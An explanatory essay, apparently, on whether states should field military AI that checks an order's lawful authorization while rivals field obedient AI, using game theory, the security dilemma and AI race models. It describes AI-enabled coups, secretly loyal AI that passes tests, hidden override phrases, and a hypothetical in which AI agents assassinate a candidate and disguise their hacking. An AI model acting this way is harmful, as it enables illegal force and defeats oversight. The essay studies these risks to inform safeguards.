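# Adopting AI that checks authorization while rival states field fully obedient AI

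## Authorization-checking AI, obedient AI and the objection from rivals

Authorization-checking AI carries out a consequential order only after confirming that the person or body giving it has lawful authority. Fully obedient AI carries out any order from whoever controls it, without checking whether the order is authorized. A government can buy or build either kind for its armed forces, police and ministries. Whether it should choose the first while rival states choose the second is a question about both the legal control of armed force and competition between armed states.

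The military systems in service in 2025 were closer to obedient AI than to AI that checks authorization. Designers build such systems only to follow instructions and leave human operators to ensure that the instructions are legal, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group might use AI to seize a state. The argument over authorization checks is about what should happen when AI also takes over the operators' work.

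*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar idea from legal scholarship, AI agents that are loyal to the person or office they serve, but only within the law. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which weigh a legal prohibition like any other drawback and break it whenever doing so serves the boss. These categories don't exactly match authorization-checking and obedient AI. Law-following AI has to respect a broad body of law in everything it does, whereas authorization-checking AI has to settle one legal question, whether this person may give this order. A henchman may also choose an illegal method on its own and hide it even from its boss, which takes more initiative than full obedience requires.

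### One order, two systems

An imaginary republic's constitution permits armed force in the capital only after the president has declared an emergency in writing and parliament has confirmed the declaration. A president who has just lost an election orders the defence network to station armed drones over parliament and the election commission, without having declared an emergency.

| Stage | Fully obedient AI | Authorization-checking AI |
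|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The president, or anyone else who has gained control of the system | The president, acting through the office's own credentials |
| What the system checks | That the order comes from its controller | That the order comes from the president, and that the legislature's register holds a confirmed declaration |
| What follows | The drones take off | The drones stay on the ground; the system names the missing document and will act once it arrives |
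| Who learns of it | The president's staff | The president's staff, the legislature and a court |
| What the log holds | Whatever the controller chooses to keep | The order, the sender, the time, the rule and the reason for refusal, with a copy that the president cannot erase |

Authorization-checking AI and obedient AI both check who is giving an order. A weapon that took orders from anyone would be useless to its owner, because the enemy could command it too. Authorization-checking AI also checks whether the person is authorized to give that order.

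The refusal is also narrow, since the drones do not arrest the president or defend the parliament. The president can still ask the legislature for confirmation, send human soldiers instead, or tell engineers to remove the check. A less visible way around the check is a hidden override, which makes a system that appears to check authorization obey without checking. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists this among the problems still to solve and gives the example of a secret phrase that switches off the legal constraints.

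The log matters because a court or legislature will have to work from it afterwards. O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI henchmen could have erasable memory, which would leave investigators with less evidence than human accomplices do. Forethought recommends that AI developers log and review patterns of use, since some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions. The log should record reasons as well as events. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, link being able to contest an AI agent's decision to understanding its rationale.

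The example is harder if the president has a document authorizing his order. In the United States, the Insurrection Act lets a president deploy the military at home if he himself determines that ordinary law enforcement is inadequate. Ghiotto, in *(Un)Lawful Orders*, imagines a president who loses an election, invokes the Act, and declares his opponent to be the root cause of the insurgency. Invoking the Act gives whatever he orders next a "gloss of lawfulness". A check of form, which only verifies that the right document carries the right signature, would let the drones fly. A check of substance would have to establish whether there is an insurrection at all, which cannot be looked up in any register.

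Anyone with the power to sign can satisfy a formal check, while a substantive check is harder to satisfy with paperwork but carries a greater risk of false refusal, where the AI refuses an order that was authorized. One remedy is to require more signatures, so that other people supply the judgement the AI lacks. The invented republic does this by bringing in its legislature. Forethought suggests much the same for real armies, proposing that orders pass through several officials or need approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judicial veto.

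*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which criticises the proposal by O'Keefe and his co-authors, points out that systems trained by deep learning are not code in the ordinary sense and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to deterministic rules. This is mostly a problem for the substantive check. Ordinary software can compare a signature with a register before the order reaches any learned model, but the model itself must decide whether a riot amounts to an insurrection, and only testing can provide assurance that it will decide correctly. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept this, since they want the government to evaluate each agent before deployment and to deploy only those that reach a minimum score.

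Another open question is whose interpretation of the law the AI applies. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the US president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If it would, and the AI had to accept the view of the president's own lawyers, a substantive check would be reduced to a formal one. The underlying law is not very clear either. An article in Lawfare proposes six ways Congress could clarify what makes a military order illegal and what to do when its illegality is uncertain.

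### Three scopes of check

A state that wants such checks has to decide which orders trigger them. The narrowest choice is a domestic-use check, which applies only to orders to use the AI against the state's own population, officials or institutions. The drones over the parliament would trigger it, but an order to sink a foreign warship would not, so a system with only this check would sink the ship as readily as a fully obedient one. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan make their firmest demand for law-following AI in domestic surveillance, investigation, prosecution, law enforcement and incarceration, and don't require it for jobs such as designing leaflets for national parks.

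A war-initiation check confirms that the body legally entitled to start hostilities has approved them. Where the constitution gives that decision to a legislature, the check would block a first strike that the president ordered alone. Once the legislature has approved the war, the check no longer applies.

A conduct check confirms that a particular attack complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. It applies to every attack for as long as the fighting lasts. Like the other two checks, it concerns authority, because even a commander with a valid commission has no lawful authority to order a war crime, such as giving no quarter to survivors.

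Human soldiers do not have all three powers of refusal. *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, explains that soldiers who doubt an order may consider only some of the legal limits on their government, notably those that protect human dignity. Courts presume that orders are lawful and have refused to let soldiers challenge that presumption by disobeying. Soldiers therefore cannot enforce certain basic limits on the power to make war. A conduct check would give a machine roughly the discretion soldiers already have, but a war-initiation check would give it a power the law denies them.

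The law is less clear on the use of force at home. A soldier must refuse an order to murder a politician, but *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that follows when a senior commander disobeys an apparently lawful order to use force domestically. Anyone writing an authorization check for domestic use would have to settle in advance questions that the law has so far left to generals in a crisis.

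These checks differ from keeping a human in the loop, which means requiring a person to approve an action, typically an attack, before the machine performs it. That requirement limits the machine's autonomy, as do most of the safeguards in United States Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It does not limit the machine's obedience. A colonel loyal to the defeated president could approve every drone's position, which would satisfy the requirement without stopping the coup.

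An off switch can't replace an authorization check either, because the person who holds it is normally the controller. The president could use it to halt drones that misbehave, but the parliament would have no way to halt drones that obey him. If a court held the switch, it would work as a veto, which is one form of authorization check carried out by people.

### Why anyone wants such checks

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues write that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of the military, the police, other security forces and the bureaucracy, whose members might refuse. Forethought likewise says that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do so.

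Individual officers are not a very good check on unlawful orders. In *What Happens if the President Issues a Potentially Illegal Order* (2024), an article on Military.com, Ghiotto reports that lawyers review most orders at senior levels, but that they report to the commander they advise and cannot stop him from acting. The commander has a duty to reject an order if he concludes that it is unlawful, but Ghiotto doubts that many would. The legal standard is vague, an officer who wrongly refuses faces serious legal and professional consequences, and the safe course is to follow any order with a plausible justification. He fears that the military could end up as the vanguard of a presidential coup. The issue has been a subject of debate in American politics since November 2025, when six Democratic legislators released a video reminding service members that their oath requires them to refuse illegal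 orders. The Nation (2026) connects the issue to the deployment of the National Guard in American cities, and concedes that resistance within the military is not easy.

People can check a coup because it needs many of them to comply, and its leaders cannot know beforehand who will. AI removes that uncertainty because a thousand drones running the same model share one disposition, which a leader can discover by testing a single copy.

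According to Forethought's report, military competition pushes armies to automate. Heads of state press for systems that obey them, which they can justify because they are often the formal commanders of those armies. It is hard to specify what the AI should do when legal authorities disagree, and in a crisis nobody takes the time. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robot soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without saying which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. Even a partly automated army could be enough for a coup, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when their leaders could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

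Authorization checks would address only part of this problem. The report names three dangers: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with a secret loyalty that passes every test, and exclusive access to powerful AI by a few people. A check built into military AI deals with the first. It doesn't help if the check is a sham or if the plotters build their own weapons in secret. The argument also concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. Its historical evidence is about coups carried out by people, and the part about AI is reasoning from scenarios. That is a fair way to prepare for something that has not happened, but it provides no estimate of the risk to weigh against a military loss.

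O'Keefe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering deterrence. Officials obey the law partly because they fear prison, lawsuits and disgrace, but an AI agent need not fear any of these for itself. Their main illustration is based on a hypothetical in Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision on presidential immunity, in which a president orders the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Their version is set in 2032 and replaces the team with "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI agents for sensitive cyber operations. President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens and would rather face his running mate, so she secretly orders the team, through an AI adviser, to kill Stephens. The agents study his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan, imitating the coding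 style of foreign hackers to hide their involvement.

An identity check would not stop the order in this story, because the order really does come from the commander in chief. It also travels over a channel that exists for a good reason, to preserve the president's control of the forces if she cannot reach the secretary of defense. Only a check on whether any president has the authority to give such an order would stop it. Human soldiers, who have a legal duty to refuse, are supposed to provide that check.

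Most abuses would be smaller. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan mention tax agents that pick political opponents for audit and leave no record of the decision. They propose that Congress fund government AI agents only if the agents demonstrably follow the law. Punishment after the fact is a weaker remedy against the government than against private parties, because immunity doctrines shield the government and its officials. O'Keefe and colleagues report that few participants at the 2025 workshop, which took a largely critical look at the idea of law-following AI, disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

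### The view that armies will not accept it

One reply is that the question is moot because no army will accept a weapon that can refuse orders. Forethought, which favours the checks, acknowledges that to lower the risk of a coup, military AI would have to make its own judgements and sometimes refuse an order even when a military leader insists that it is legal. People may be reluctant to trust AI with such decisions, especially in legally complicated situations. They may also doubt that it would help, since a leader could use AI to craft a justification that persuades the system to cooperate. Armies also plan on the assumption that units will follow orders, so a commander who cannot predict when his drones will refuse has a problem even if every refusal is legally correct.

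Recent American policy gives this view some support. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, which orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster and to make it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. The Pentagon must also revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects operational authorities and the chain of command. "Steerable" and "controllable" sound like obedience. Respect for the chain of command could also mean obedience, or it could mean rejecting orders from outside the chain, which would be a simple authorization check.

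In March 2026, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and restricted the use of its technology in military contracts. According to a Reuters report relayed by Fudan University, the cause was a disagreement over limits on the use of Anthropic's model Claude, particularly for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. This is weaker evidence than it appears about whether militaries would accept AI that checks authorization, because the dispute was over a private supplier's terms of use and no AI had refused an order as unauthorized. A defence ministry that rejects rules from a vendor might still accept them from a legislature. Armies already recognize a duty to refuse some orders and train their officers in it, but they have not yet had to accept refusals from a system that no superior can persuade or relieve of command.

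### The objection from rivals

Even if an army is willing to use AI that checks authorization, competition from rival states poses a more serious difficulty. O'Keefe and colleagues touch on this when they consider whether governments should do without AI agents. They warn that if the United States hesitated, foreign competitors "might show no such qualms", and it might then feel it had little choice but to follow. They offer law-following AI as a way to keep up without inviting tyranny. But if competition makes it dangerous to do without AI agents, it may also be dangerous to field agents that stop to check authorization.

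Someone who accepts the whole argument about coups can still hold this objection. It has four premises.

1. **Rivals will field fully obedient AI.** A ruler who answers to no independent court or legislature has little reason to build a machine that consults one. He has every reason to want soldiers who cannot defect.

2. **Checks reduce fighting power.** A check takes time, depends on information that may be missing in war, and sometimes produces a false refusal. O'Keefe and his co-authors themselves call every built-in legal constraint a tax on the goals of the person the AI serves. The battlefield cost is the resulting loss in a state's ability to deter or defeat a foreign enemy.

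3. **That loss outweighs the domestic protection.** A coup at home is a possibility, while the rival's army already exists. If the rival wins, the constitution that the checks were there to protect may go down with the state, and its citizens will live under obedient AI anyway, in foreign hands.

4. **No agreement can remove the disparity.** A rival could promise to install the same checks and then take them out with a software update, or leave a hidden override in place from the start. An inspector might see no difference. The state that kept its word would bear the battlefield cost alone.

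If all four premises hold, a state that adopts authorization checks when its enemy does not will lose more in strength than it gains in protection. It should then build fully obedient AI and look for another way to guard against its own leaders.

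## Which strategic game two rival states are playing

The objection from rivals is an argument about a game in the mathematical sense, a situation in which each side's best choice may depend on the other's. Which game the two states are playing depends on how much a state gains at home from authorization checks and how much it loses abroad. The objection seems to describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better without checks whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had them. With different gains and losses, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state wants checks provided the other has them too, or one in which checks are the better choice whatever the rival does.

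### Four outcomes

Suppose that states A and B each choose once between checks and obedience, without knowing what the other will choose. A state with checks gains domestic protection, because its own leaders will find it harder to seize power with its AI. If its rival has no checks, it also pays the battlefield cost. The rival then enjoys a military advantage, whose value to the rival need not equal the battlefield cost. When both states have checks, the checks hamper both forces equally and neither gains on the other. Setting the payoff at zero when both field obedient AI gives this table:

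| | B adopts checks | B fields obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts checks** | Each gets protection | A gets protection minus battlefield cost; B gets the advantage |
| **A fields obedient AI** | A gets the advantage; B gets protection minus battlefield cost | Each gets 0 |

The numbers in the following tables are invented. Protection is worth 3 in all of them, and each cell gives A's payoff first. If the battlefield cost and the advantage are both 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

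| | B adopts checks | B fields obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts checks** | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| **A fields obedient AI** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

If B adopts checks, A gets 3 from checks and 5 from obedience. If B fields obedient AI, A gets −2 from checks and 0 from obedience. A does better with obedient AI in either case, and so does B, so both finish on 0 although both could have had 3. (Playing the game again and again can change this, because each state can then respond to what the other did last time.)

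Now let the advantage be worth only 1, with the battlefield cost still at 5. This is a stag hunt:

| | B adopts checks | B fields obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts checks** | 3, 3 | −2, 1 |
| **A fields obedient AI** | 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

The name comes from a story of Rousseau's, which Jervis (1978) uses in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to explain why states that want the same thing may fail to get it. Hunters who all stay at their posts will trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, yet a hunter who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit. In the table, A prefers checks if B has them (3 against 1) and obedience if B does not (0 against −2). With these numbers, A prefers checks only if it thinks the probability that B will adopt them is above one half.

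The advantage can matter much less than the battlefield disadvantage, because a state that only wants to keep what it has gains little from being stronger than its neighbour but may lose a great deal from being weaker. Jervis adds that military superiority may not yield territory, and that territory may be expensive to garrison or hard to assimilate.

Finally, suppose that the battlefield cost and the advantage are both 2:

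| | B adopts checks | B fields obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A fields obedient AI** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A now gets 3 rather than 2 if B has checks, and 1 rather than 0 if B does not. It is still weaker than an obedient B and would prefer B to have checks too, but it has no reason to copy B.

If the battlefield cost is 2 but the advantage is worth 4, the game is instead chicken, named after two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each state would like to be the only one with obedient AI. But a state that is certain its rival will field obedient AI still does better with checks, getting 1 instead of 0.

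Against an obedient rival, checks are the better choice whenever the protection they provide at home outweighs the disadvantage they create on the battlefield. The value of a military advantage over the rival matters only if the rival might adopt checks. A state that accepts the objection's first premise, that its rival will field obedient AI, can therefore ignore the left-hand column of every table. It should field obedient AI in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and adopt checks in the other two games.

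Writing out all the outcomes helps because people arguing about a rival tend to skip some. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and recommended building, but it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. The argument that a state needs obedient AI because its rival will have it can go wrong similarly by leaving out what obedient AI might do at home.

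### The condition for adopting checks alone

Domestic protection and battlefield cost are both changes in expected loss. In any year, a state with obedient AI runs some risk that someone at home will seize power, and some risk of a war that it might lose. Its expected loss for the year is the risk of a seizure times the loss from a seizure, plus the risk of war times the chance of defeat times the loss from defeat. Checks lower the risk of a seizure and raise the chance of defeat. If they leave the risk of war unchanged, they reduce the total loss when:

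(fall in yearly risk of a seizure) × (loss from a seizure) > (yearly risk of war) × (rise in the chance of defeat) × (loss from defeat)

The left side is domestic protection and the right side is battlefield cost.

In this example, again with invented numbers, checks cut the yearly risk of a seizure from 1% to 0.25%, the risk of war is 2% a year, and a seizure would be exactly as bad as defeat. Dividing the yearly gain of 0.75 percentage points by the 2% risk of war gives 0.375, so checks are worthwhile unless they raise the chance of losing a war by more than 37.5 percentage points. For a state that had a 40% chance of losing, checks would do more harm than good only if they raised that chance above 77.5%. The threshold is this high because weaker forces do harm only in the 2% of years that bring a war.

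The threshold falls in proportion if a seizure is less bad than defeat. For someone who thinks a seizure is a tenth as bad, the threshold is 3.75 points, and a few false refusals at the wrong moment might do that much damage. The threshold also falls if leaders can usually get around the checks. If the checks reduce the risk of a seizure only from 1% to 0.9%, the threshold is 5 points even when the losses are equal.

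How the loss from defeat compares with the loss from a seizure of power is a matter of judgement. A state can lose a war over a distant island and keep its constitution, although the objection from rivals equates defeat with conquest. The loss from defeat in the condition is an average over all the wars the state might lose. A seizure of power with obedient AI could last longer than earlier dictatorships did, because the new ruler would not have to worry about soldiers who stop obeying.

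Checks that make a state fight worse can also make others more likely to attack it. Suppose that checks raise the risk of war from 2% to 3% a year and the chance of defeat in a war from 40% to 45%. The yearly chance of fighting a war and losing it then rises from 0.8% (2% × 40%) to 1.35% (3% × 45%). This 0.55-point increase is smaller than the 0.75-point reduction in the yearly chance of a seizure, so checks are still worthwhile if a seizure and a defeat are equally bad. They stop being worthwhile if a seizure is less than about 73% as bad as a defeat. If the risk of war stayed at 2%, as assumed so far, that threshold would be about 13%.

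Most of the added harm comes from the additional wars. They would add 0.40 points even at the old odds, and the worse odds in those wars add another 0.05. Fighting worse in wars that would have happened anyway adds only 0.10. The calculation also understates the harm from checks, because it counts a war that the state does not lose as harmless. The yearly chance of such a war rises from 1.2% to 1.65%. If getting through one is more than about 44% as bad as defeat, the whole margin in favor of checks disappears. For a state considering checks, its rival's view of its strength can therefore matter more than how well it would actually fight.

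### The security dilemma

Whether a somewhat weaker state is in danger depends on its military situation. Jervis's article is about the security dilemma, which arises because many of the ways a state can make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large threatened any other country with a coast. People within a country can more easily protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows.

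A check on domestic use protects a parliament from a president who would send drones against it, and it doesn't make a rival state less secure. If fully obedient AI does fight better, adopting it does make a rival less secure, so even a government that buys it only to keep up gives its rival a reason to do without checks too.

Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. In the tables above, a state is exploited when it has checks and its rival does not. A state that can survive this outcome can wait to see what its rival does instead of guessing. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait to stop an aggressor until his intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on every side and would by then have been in grave danger. A state in Austria's position has a higher risk of war to enter in the adoption condition. If that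 risk is 10% a year, with the other numbers in the example unchanged and no further effect on the risk of war, the threshold falls from 37.5 points to 7.5.

Officials can also disagree about how exposed their state is. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, its opponents thought the country could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead, while its advocates expected a catastrophe if that happened. Two people could similarly agree on how authorization checks would affect an army and still disagree about whether the state can safely adopt them.

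How severe the dilemma is depends on two variables, one of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. Wars are then short, striking first helps, and states react to ambiguous signs because waiting for clear ones is too dangerous. European governments believed before 1914 that attack had the advantage, but the war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured defence.

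Checks do the most military harm when attack has the advantage. A war-initiation check delays the first strike in a situation that favours striking first, and the war may be over before the army can recover from a wrongful refusal on the first morning. When defence has the advantage, a state that fears an attack prepares to receive it. A war-initiation check then does very little harm, provided the law lets the forces respond to an attack without waiting for a vote. A unit that wrongly holds its fire may lose some ground, but the army has time to recover.

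Jervis also asks how much a state has to spend to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. If the answer is well under a dollar, a state can make up for the strength it loses to authorization checks by spending more on defence. He treats nuclear deterrence as equivalent to a strong defence, because an attacker can expect destruction in return. A state with a secure nuclear force can therefore accept some loss of conventional strength without risking its existence, though it may still put its allies at risk.

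It is hard to say whether new weapons favour offence or defence. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses suggested that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the defender's advantage, but later ones cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to give a firm judgement. Drone swarms will probably be no easier to judge.

The other variable is whether observers can tell forces meant for defence from forces meant for attack. If they can, states content with the status quo can recognize each other, get a warning when another state starts buying weapons for attack, and agree to ban such weapons. Fortifications are the clearest example of a defensive force, but Jervis also includes armies that fight well only on their own soil. Citizen militias may be neither able nor willing to invade, and soldiers who believed only defensive wars were just would fight badly, if at all,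 in a war of conquest.

A war-initiation check would give a machine something like this disposition. AI that defends its own territory at once, but crosses a border only after the legislature has voted, is not much use for a surprise attack ordered by a president alone. But it isn't purely defensive, because a legislature can vote for a war of conquest. The other two checks do even less to separate defence from attack, because neither depends on whether a war is defensive.

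A more basic problem is that a state may get no warning if its rival abandons authorization checks. Jervis argues that a state gets a warning because its rival can rarely disguise the purchase of offensive weapons and usually needs a fair amount of time to acquire them. Authorization checks are software, so a rival could fake them or remove them overnight. Even a sincere commitment to keep them may not last, since leaders cannot bind their successors.

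The two variables give four possible worlds. The worst is one where attack has the advantage and attacking forces look like defending ones. The safest is one where defence has the advantage and the forces look different. Jervis thinks that most periods of history came closest to a third, where defence has the advantage but the forces look alike. Since checks are hard to see, adopting them will rarely make a state's forces look more defensive. How much a state loses by adopting them will depend mainly on whether attack or defence has the advantage.

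### What models of an AI race assume

Several researchers have modelled competition over AI as a game, and some of their results seem to support the objection from rivals. They usually get these results by assuming that safety makes a competitor slower or weaker, which is more plausible for some kinds of safety than for others.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has a degree of enmity, e, towards the others. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers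 another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing to another team is worth s × e. But there was a 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway, in which case it has only increased the risk of disaster by ε. The expected gain, ε × s × e/µ, equals the expected loss, ε/n, when s = µ/(e × n). If µ is at least e × n, every team chooses full safety. With two teams, complete enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, which makes the chance of disaster one half. Halving the enmity brings both teams to full safety.

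In this model, safety reduces capability by definition. This describes a conduct check reasonably well, since such a check can delay any attack. It fits a domestic-use check less well, because orders to use AI at home are mostly not orders to fight a foreign enemy, so the check may reduce capability only a little. A disaster in the model also hurts every team, whereas a coup mainly hurts the country where it happens. One result applies fairly directly. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses more safety the further ahead it is. Similarly, a state that is much stronger than its rival can adopt checks that it might not risk against an equal.

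*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the most extreme form of the fear of coming second, in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In this model, the second state to deploy AGI has no chance of keeping control, so each state prefers to deploy first even if its chance of success is slim. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", competitors deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a net loss. A state with authorization checks is in a much better position than the second state in this race, because it has the AI and can use it for any authorized purpose. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether even the winner of the race could completely dominate the losers.

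In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) describe a "geopolitical safety prisoner's dilemma" in which states rationally sacrifice verification to preserve their capability relative to others. This is a prisoner's dilemma only if safety slows the growth of capability, since otherwise a state would gain nothing by sacrificing safety. In their account it does, because verifying AI agents' work takes up human experts' scarce time.

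Checking the form of an authorization takes very little time, because ordinary software can do it. Catalini and colleagues expect cryptographic proofs of where something came from to lower the cost of verification. Checking the substance of an authorization requires judgement, so it is much closer to the expensive verification they describe. Their dilemma could therefore apply to checks of substance but not to checks of form.

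*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how AI models behave in strategic situations, includes a military example. The defence minister of a mid-sized state has to choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones and accelerating their deployment, while the country's main rival makes the same choice. The minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival accepts limits. The worst is to accept limits while the rival secretly accelerates and its drone swarms outmatch the minister's piloted aircraft. Both states would be better off if both accepted limits than if both accelerated.

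This scenario is a prisoner's dilemma because the researchers asked a language model to write one. They had the model match risks from a catalogue to games that might describe them, then write a story for each match with the payoffs in the order the game requires. The risks that involved strategic interaction matched three games each on average. Two people read 30 of the stories and agreed on the game in 26. Their agreement is good evidence that the stories are clear, but not evidence about the payoffs of real states.

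The scenario also assumes that restraint means giving up the weapon, so a minister who accepted the limits would be sending piloted aircraft against swarms. A minister who adopted authorization checks would still have swarms, so the military loss should be smaller, and the minister might not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states racing to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race China assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that the race therefore endangers even the winner. A rival might attack before the winner completed its project, and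 the winner might lose control of the AI. If it kept control, the few people in charge would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a successful coup far more likely.

In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

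Katzke and Futerman expect a race to draw resources away from research on controlling AI, but their main argument requires powerful AI to be dangerous to the state that owns it, not safety to slow capability. The argument applies well to authorization checks, since protection against that danger is the domestic protection listed in the tables above. They even compare the constitutional principles that a superintelligence would need with a soldier's refusal of illegal orders, and they doubt that anyone could do the necessary work in the hurry and secrecy of a race.

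The payoffs in their illustration are much too favourable when applied to authorization checks, however. A gap as large as the one between 10 and 1 makes sense if racing could lead to a war between great powers or to AI that nobody controls, because both states would suffer. But when a rival does without authorization checks, its own population bears most of the added risk of a coup, and the other state suffers mainly from the military disadvantage. In the stag hunt table above, A needed to think B was more than 50% likely to adopt checks.

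Katzke and Futerman also give an example that favours the objection from rivals. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A state concerned only with its own survival would build it. A government could reason the same way about obedient AI if it feared its rival more than its own future leaders. The adoption condition includes that comparison but also accounts for how much the checks change each risk.

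### When the ruler's payoffs differ from the state's

All these games treat a state as one player with one set of payoffs, but particular people decide which AI a state buys, and their interests may differ from the state's. Authorization checks protect the constitution against whoever holds power. A president who intends to leave office on time benefits from this protection like everyone else, but it works against a president who means to stay after losing an election.

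Rivalry with another state can even be useful to such a leader. Jervis observes that when a foreign conflict has welcome domestic effects, the conflict does less harm on balance and cooperation becomes more difficult. If an arms race would give a leader forces personally loyal to him, he has less reason to want it to end.

The same applies to the rival's leader. Take the game in which checks were best for both states, with the battlefield cost and the advantage both at 2, and give B a ruler who answers to no court or legislature. He values checks at −3 instead of 3, because they would limit what he can do:

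| | B's ruler adopts checks | B's ruler fields obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts checks** | 3, −3 | 1, 2 |
| **A fields obedient AI** | 2, −5 | 0, 0 |

B's ruler fields obedient AI whatever A does, even if his country would be better off with checks. A still does better with checks, getting a payoff of 1 rather than 0. If the battlefield disadvantage of checks were 5, the ruler would make the same choice, but A would do better to field obedient AI too, because checks would leave it with −2. The ruler's motives determine what A will face, but A's best response still depends on how much checks protect it at home and how much they weaken it on the battlefield.

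The rival ruler's motives affect what state A can achieve by reassuring him. In a stag hunt, a state that fears exploitation will adopt AI that checks authorization once it trusts its rival to do the same. Reassurance won't persuade a ruler who rejects these checks because they would limit his power at home. But he has reason to be wary of fully obedient AI, because it would also obey a general who took control of it from him.

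## What fully obedient AI means in China and Russia

Few autocrats would want AI that a mutinous general could take over. A ruler who fears his army wants AI that obeys only him, which has to check who is entitled to give an order. The objection about rival states assumes they will field fully obedient AI, which such rulers have reason to avoid.

"Obedient" is therefore not the same as "autocratic", and "checking" is not the same as "democratic". Imagine a one-party state with armed drones stationed near its capital. A general might order them to surround the ruler's residence. Or the ruler might order them to arrest the party's leadership committee, which is about to vote him out. What happens depends on whose orders the drones take:

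| The drones obey | The general's order | The ruler's order |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever is at the console | They fly if the operator sides with the general | They fly if the operator sides with the ruler |
| The general staff | They fly if the staff backs the general | They fly if the staff backs the ruler |
| The ruler | They refuse | They fly |
| The leadership committee | They refuse | They refuse |

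Drones are fully obedient in the strict sense only if they obey whoever is at the console. If the law gives command to a ruler or committee, drones that confirm their orders came from that ruler or committee are authorization-checking AI. Such drones would not protect the population from its leaders, but they would refuse orders from a rebellious colonel.

### The party and the gun

China already has a human version of an authorization check. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the Communist Party's army, and only the party's Central Military Commission, which normally has seven members, may mobilise it. Mao wrote in 1938 that "the party commands the gun". He also wanted to ensure that the army would not decide who led the party, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Communist Party and the military*. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, Premier Wen Jiabao, the head of the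 government, tried to send troops to help with the rescue on the first day. The PLA refused to move without the commission's order, as the party's rules required, and that order came the next day.

Lower down, a commander and a political commissar jointly command each unit, and a party committee makes decisions for each major unit (Saxena, 2024, *Three Political Reforms of PLA under Xi*). Requiring this additional approval protects the party. Forethought proposed a similar arrangement, in which several officials must approve an order, to protect democracies from coups.

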